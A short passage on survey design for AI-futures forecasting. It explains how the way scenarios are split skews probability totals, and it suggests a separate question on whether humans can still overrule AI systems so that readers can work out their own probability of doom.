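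A survey could directly measure the effect of splitting by randomly assigning respondents to two groups with different lists. The first group would see three kinds of bad future and one broad good one, and the second would see three kinds of good future and one broad bad one. If the total for bad futures were 30% in the first group and 15% in the second, the difference in lists would account for about half of the first group's figure.

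When people disagree about definitions, adding a separate question often works better than adding another scenario. For example, asking forecasters whether humans could still replace or overrule the AI systems in charge would divide Singularia into futures with and without human control. Forecasters would have to give one more number, but readers who disagree about whether living comfortably without power counts as doom could each calculate their own probability of doom.
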